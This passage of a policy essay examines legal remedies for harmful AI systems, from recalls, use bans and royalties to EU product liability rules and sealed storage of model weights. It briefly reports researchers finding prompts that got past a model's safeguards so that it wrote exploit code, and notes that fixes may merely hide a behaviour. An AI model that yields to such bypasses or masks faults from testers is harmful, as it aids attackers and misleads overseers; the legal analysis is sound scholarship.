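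Kaminski's review in Jotwell describes recalls in general as an escalating set of remedies. A warning label or minor repair may be enough for a small danger. If neither is enough, the seller may have to stop production and offer refunds.

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill reached the top of that scale in 2021, after a child died and customers reported more than 70 incidents. The company stopped selling it and offered refunds. Lee notes that sales resumed about two years later, once regulators had approved a guard for the rear of the machine. Peloton could return to the market because it still had the design. The equivalent of a deletion order would have required it to destroy its blueprints too.

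An ordinary recall depends on owners responding, which is its weak point. According to figures Lee cites, about 88 per cent of the roughly 67 million affected Takata airbags in the United States were off the road by April 2024, a decade after the recall went nationwide, leaving about 8 million still on the road.

### Waymo's software recalls

A company can recall defective software without withdrawing its service entirely. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driverless taxis because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, Tuoi Tre News' *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis* (2026) reports. Officials knew of several such cases in San Francisco and Phoenix. All the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), but Waymo said it was still running its service as normal on surface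 streets.

Waymo's remedy was a software fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo operates the fleet itself, so it did not have to persuade thousands of owners to bring in their cars.

But installing a fix in every car does not guarantee that it works. Waymo had issued another recall in December 2025 because its taxis were driving past stopped school buses. Its recall filing reported no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025, before it filed that recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after the software was corrected.

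The timing of the incidents suggests that the repair failed but does not prove it. Suppose the taxis passed 10 stopped school buses in 10 million miles before the update and 15 in 30 million miles after it. Most of the incidents would have followed the update, even though it had halved the rate per mile. The agency needs to know how far the cars drove near school buses before and after the update, and whether people became more likely to report incidents.

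Regulators could use the same procedure for AI models. They would require a repair, keep collecting reports, and reopen the case if the harm continued. This would also help them catch repairs that only hide a behaviour, which may pass their first tests and fail later.

### What carries over to a hosted model

Suppose a vendor runs our hiring model on its own servers for 300 employers, and a test shows that the model unfairly penalises applicants for employment gaps. The vendor could warn all 300 employers within an hour and switch them to a corrected model overnight. It could also withdraw the model while correcting it. Neither step would leave millions of faulty products in use, as the Takata airbag recall did.

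In a car recall, however, the person who receives the notice is assumed to be the one in danger. With a hiring model, the vendor's customers are employers, and the people harmed are applicants who may not know that a model scored them. If only employers were notified, rejected applicants would not learn that they had a reason to ask for a second look. A recall order for such a model should therefore require employers to contact those applicants and reconsider them.

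Refunds also work less well than deletion. If 300 employers each pay $200 a month, refunding one month's fee would cost the vendor $60,000 and give the applicants nothing.

Changing a model's weights to fix one fault can alter its answers to unrelated questions, so some business customers keep using an older version they have already tested. If the vendor allows this after a recall, the faulty model stays in service. The recall order should set a date for switching off the old version.

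A vendor cannot update model weights that other people have downloaded. In the United States, no agency has a general power to recall chatbots the way the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can recall cars.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The interruption of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can withdraw and repair a hosted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

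On 12 June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

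On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had cut off access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

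This was an export-control measure, and no court or safety agency found the model defective. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic also disputed the danger, saying that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers, who could have used another model.

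A recall would have required a pattern of failure, and a single report of a bypass would probably not have established one. Officials may need to act on less evidence when the possible harm is severe. In March 2019, US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes, and let it fly again 20 months later. Acting early is easier to defend if the measure can be reversed. If the government was wrong about Fable 5, the mistake deprived users of access for only 19 days.

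### Bans on use and outside monitoring

A ban on a particular use works best when a company is using an otherwise acceptable system badly, as in the Rite Aid case. It can also prohibit conduct that deletion would not prevent. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that asked for applicants' dates of birth and automatically rejected those above a certain age. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued in 2022 and settled the following year for $365,000. Lee points out that the settlement dealt with age discrimination, regardless of the tool the company used. If the agency had only required iTutorGroup to delete its software, a recruiter could still have rejected the same people by hand.

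A ban needs continuing supervision because the company still has the model and can resume the forbidden use. Outside monitors can test the system, read its logs and investigate complaints. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends user reporting systems with firm response deadlines, which would give a monitor evidence that the company did not select. It also recommends limits on unsafe design features and suggests data deletion and disgorgement where a company obtained data unlawfully.

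Monitoring costs money for as long as it lasts, and monitors may miss a use that the company hides. Deletion also has to be verified, but no further monitoring is needed once every copy is gone.

### Taking away a head start

A company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data may reach the market earlier than it otherwise would have. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that a court could bar the use of such a model for as long as lawful development would have taken, an idea borrowed from trade-secret law. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), former employees used their old company's secrets to develop a competing tape recorder. The courts barred them from selling it for two years, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed.

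Suppose our employer would have needed nine months to negotiate a licence for the job board's applications. A head-start ban would bar it from using its hiring model for that long. Afterwards the employer could use the model again, though it might still owe the job board money. The court would have to estimate how long the negotiations would have taken, which is easier than valuing the data's contribution to the weights.

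The effect of a nine-month head-start ban depends heavily on how long the model would stay useful. If the hiring model would stay useful for ten years, the employer would lose less than a tenth of that time. A general-purpose model that a rival will overtake in a year would lose three-quarters of its useful life, making the ban almost as severe as deletion. The ban also doesn't fix a continuing privacy violation, because the model can expose the same private information once the ban ends.

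Mukherjee and Chang are mainly concerned with models trained on the outputs of an unlawfully trained model. Under their proposal, a court that had ruled against the original model would presume that any model derived mainly from it was also tainted. The developer could rebut this by proving that the newer model had independent, lawful origins, or that retraining or effective unlearning had removed the taint. If the developer could not, the court would choose from a range of remedies. It might disable only the affected part of a model made of separable components, and would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as deliberate and continued infringement.

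The presumption would put the burden of proof on the party that has the training records. But it would apply only after a court had ruled on the original model, and that can take years. The companies may have replaced several generations of models by then.

### Royalties, profits and damages

Mukherjee and Chang also suggest a continuing royalty where a permanent ban would be disproportionate. Courts already order such royalties in patent cases. In *Paice v. Toyota* (2007), a trial judge had let Toyota keep selling hybrid cars that infringed a patent if it paid $25 for each one. The appeals court accepted that such an order could be appropriate, but sent the rate back because the judge had not explained it.

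A royalty gives the data's owner an income and keeps the model available to its users. If the company pays for each use rather than once, it also has a reason to limit uses that earn little. But a royalty in effect forces the owner to license the data. This may suit a publisher that sells licences anyway, but not a patient who never wanted a company to train on their medical records.

The royalty rate could depend on how much the data contributes to particular answers. Lee suggests training data attribution, which estimates how strongly different training examples affected an output. For example, programming manuals should affect Python code more than the *Federalist Papers*, the 1787–88 essays supporting the US Constitution, but the essays should have more effect on a speech in the style of America's founders. A court could use these estimates to divide royalties, or require the company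 to block answers that depend too heavily on unlawful data. The parties would probably dispute the method, since it produces only estimates.

Damages and the surrender of profits can produce very different sums. Suppose the hiring model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants who each lose $5,000 in wages, while the employer saves $300,000 on recruiters. Damages would cost the employer $5 million, and surrendering the profits would cost it $300,000. In privacy cases, the profits can exceed the damages because the victims may have lost no money.

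Neither remedy stops the model from running, but damages can compensate people already harmed, which no remedy aimed at the model does. Deleting the hiring model would protect next year's applicants but would not repay the wages last year's applicants lost. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) defines reparation for AI harm as both remedying the harm and restoring justice for those affected.

### New European rules on compensation

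The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for injuries caused by software. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Each member state must put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any recall of the product and how it may change as it keeps learning. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

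The directive addresses the difficulty of proving a fault inside a neural network. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume that a defect existed or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the claim is probably right.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own for a claim. A pedestrian hit by a car with faulty driving software could therefore claim compensation, but an applicant rejected by our hiring model would have to use other laws.

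Chatbots will raise harder questions because the directive does not treat information as a product. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, the company may argue that the user relied on bad information. The user's family would reply that the software was unsafe. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish bad information from unsafe software.

The directive entitles claimants only to compensation. It gives them no right to make a company repair, withdraw or delete a model, although the prospect of repeated claims may persuade the company to do so.

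### How harmful systems have come to an end

Two studies suggest that courts and regulators seldom end the use of a harmful system. Johnson and colleagues used news reports, court papers and other public records to build timelines of 40 campaigns, 16 of them from outside the United States. Owners abandoned 24 systems, most of them voluntarily.

Publicity often mattered more than legal power. Oregon's human services department had tested software to predict child maltreatment for four years, and decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. Every case that ended through enforcement by a court or government agency took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care budgets.

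Many owners tried repair before they gave up, but a more accurate surveillance system, for example, would not satisfy people who objected to surveillance.

Few owners remedied past harm. Most did not revisit earlier decisions, though British exam boards replaced algorithm-assigned grades with grades based on teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people whose care had been cut shared a $460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. The vendor that developed the Arkansas algorithm did not have to pay.

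Abandoned systems could also return under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, the company renamed itself Geolitica. It had contracts with dozens of other cities. In 2023 another police-technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use.

The 40 cases are not a random sample. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public information, and in all of them somebody had called for an end to the system. Their figure of 24 is therefore weak evidence of how often harmful systems end in general.

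Perez's October 2026 study is broader. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. He resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance and decided some of the hard cases himself. After he excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained.

In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divided as follows.

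| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical safeguard cut in at the time | 32 |

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody had the means but did not use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle. He judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126, but for physical harms, technology was missing in 80 per cent of cases.

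Perez counts a system as stopped only if the harm was interrupted while in progress. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. He does not count this as a stop, because the collision was already over. The headline figure of 80 per cent therefore includes systems that their owners later withdrew or repaired. The categories also do not separate switching a model off from destroying its weights, so the study cannot show how often models are deleted.

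The database contains only reported incidents, so dangers that somebody quietly prevented are less likely to appear in it. The classifications were also uncertain. The two models' answers matched in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the answers matched, he changed the classification of five. The finding about missing legal authority depends partly on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

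Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that regulators need ways to stop systems quickly. Giving them more power to order deletion would help less, since most deletion orders come long after the harm.

### Destroying a model or locking it away

Deleting a model also destroys evidence. Suppose a court has the hiring model destroyed in March, and in June a group of older applicants claims that it discriminated against them too. Their experts can no longer test it with paired applications, and the vendor may be unable to disprove the claim. Under the new European directive, people generally have ten years after a product reaches the market to bring a claim, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

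Deletion also removes models that researchers may want to study, either to find out why a model misbehaved or to try a new test for hidden abilities on one known to have caused harm. Clarifai's deletion of its OkCupid models removed a possible source of continuing harm, but if every copy is gone, outsiders cannot find out what those models could do.

Sealed storage would keep this evidence while stopping the company from using the model. The company could encrypt the weights and divide the key among itself, the court and an independent custodian, so that any two of them could open the file but none could alone. The company would have to show that the sealed copy worked before deleting its other copies.

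Someone could steal the sealed copy of the model, or a later owner or government could revive it. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent each year, the chance over ten years is 9.6 per cent.

A rough calculation shows when storing a model is worth the risk. Suppose the hiring model would cost $2 million to replace and an appeal has a 20 per cent chance of overturning the order against it. Deleting the model at once has an expected cost of $400,000. Storing it for a year costs $20,000, plus a 1 per cent chance of a theft that would do $5 million of harm, for an expected total of $70,000, so the court should store it. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon and a theft might do $1 billion of harm, the expected cost of storage would rise to about $10 million, and deletion would be better.

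In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all the models it has released to the public, and of later models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possible interests of the models themselves. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, so the commitment should not conflict with a deletion order.

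Anthropic has also treated deletion as a last resort for security. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it would delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not protect the model well enough by other means. It has since rewritten the policy. Perez describes the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as legally non-binding commitments to delay or withhold development or deployment.

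A court could combine storage with deletion by ordering a model sealed until the appeals are over and setting a later date for its deletion. Before that date, experts for both sides could run agreed tests on the model and preserve the results. Stealing those records would not give a thief a working model, but the records would cover only what the experts had thought to test before the deletion.
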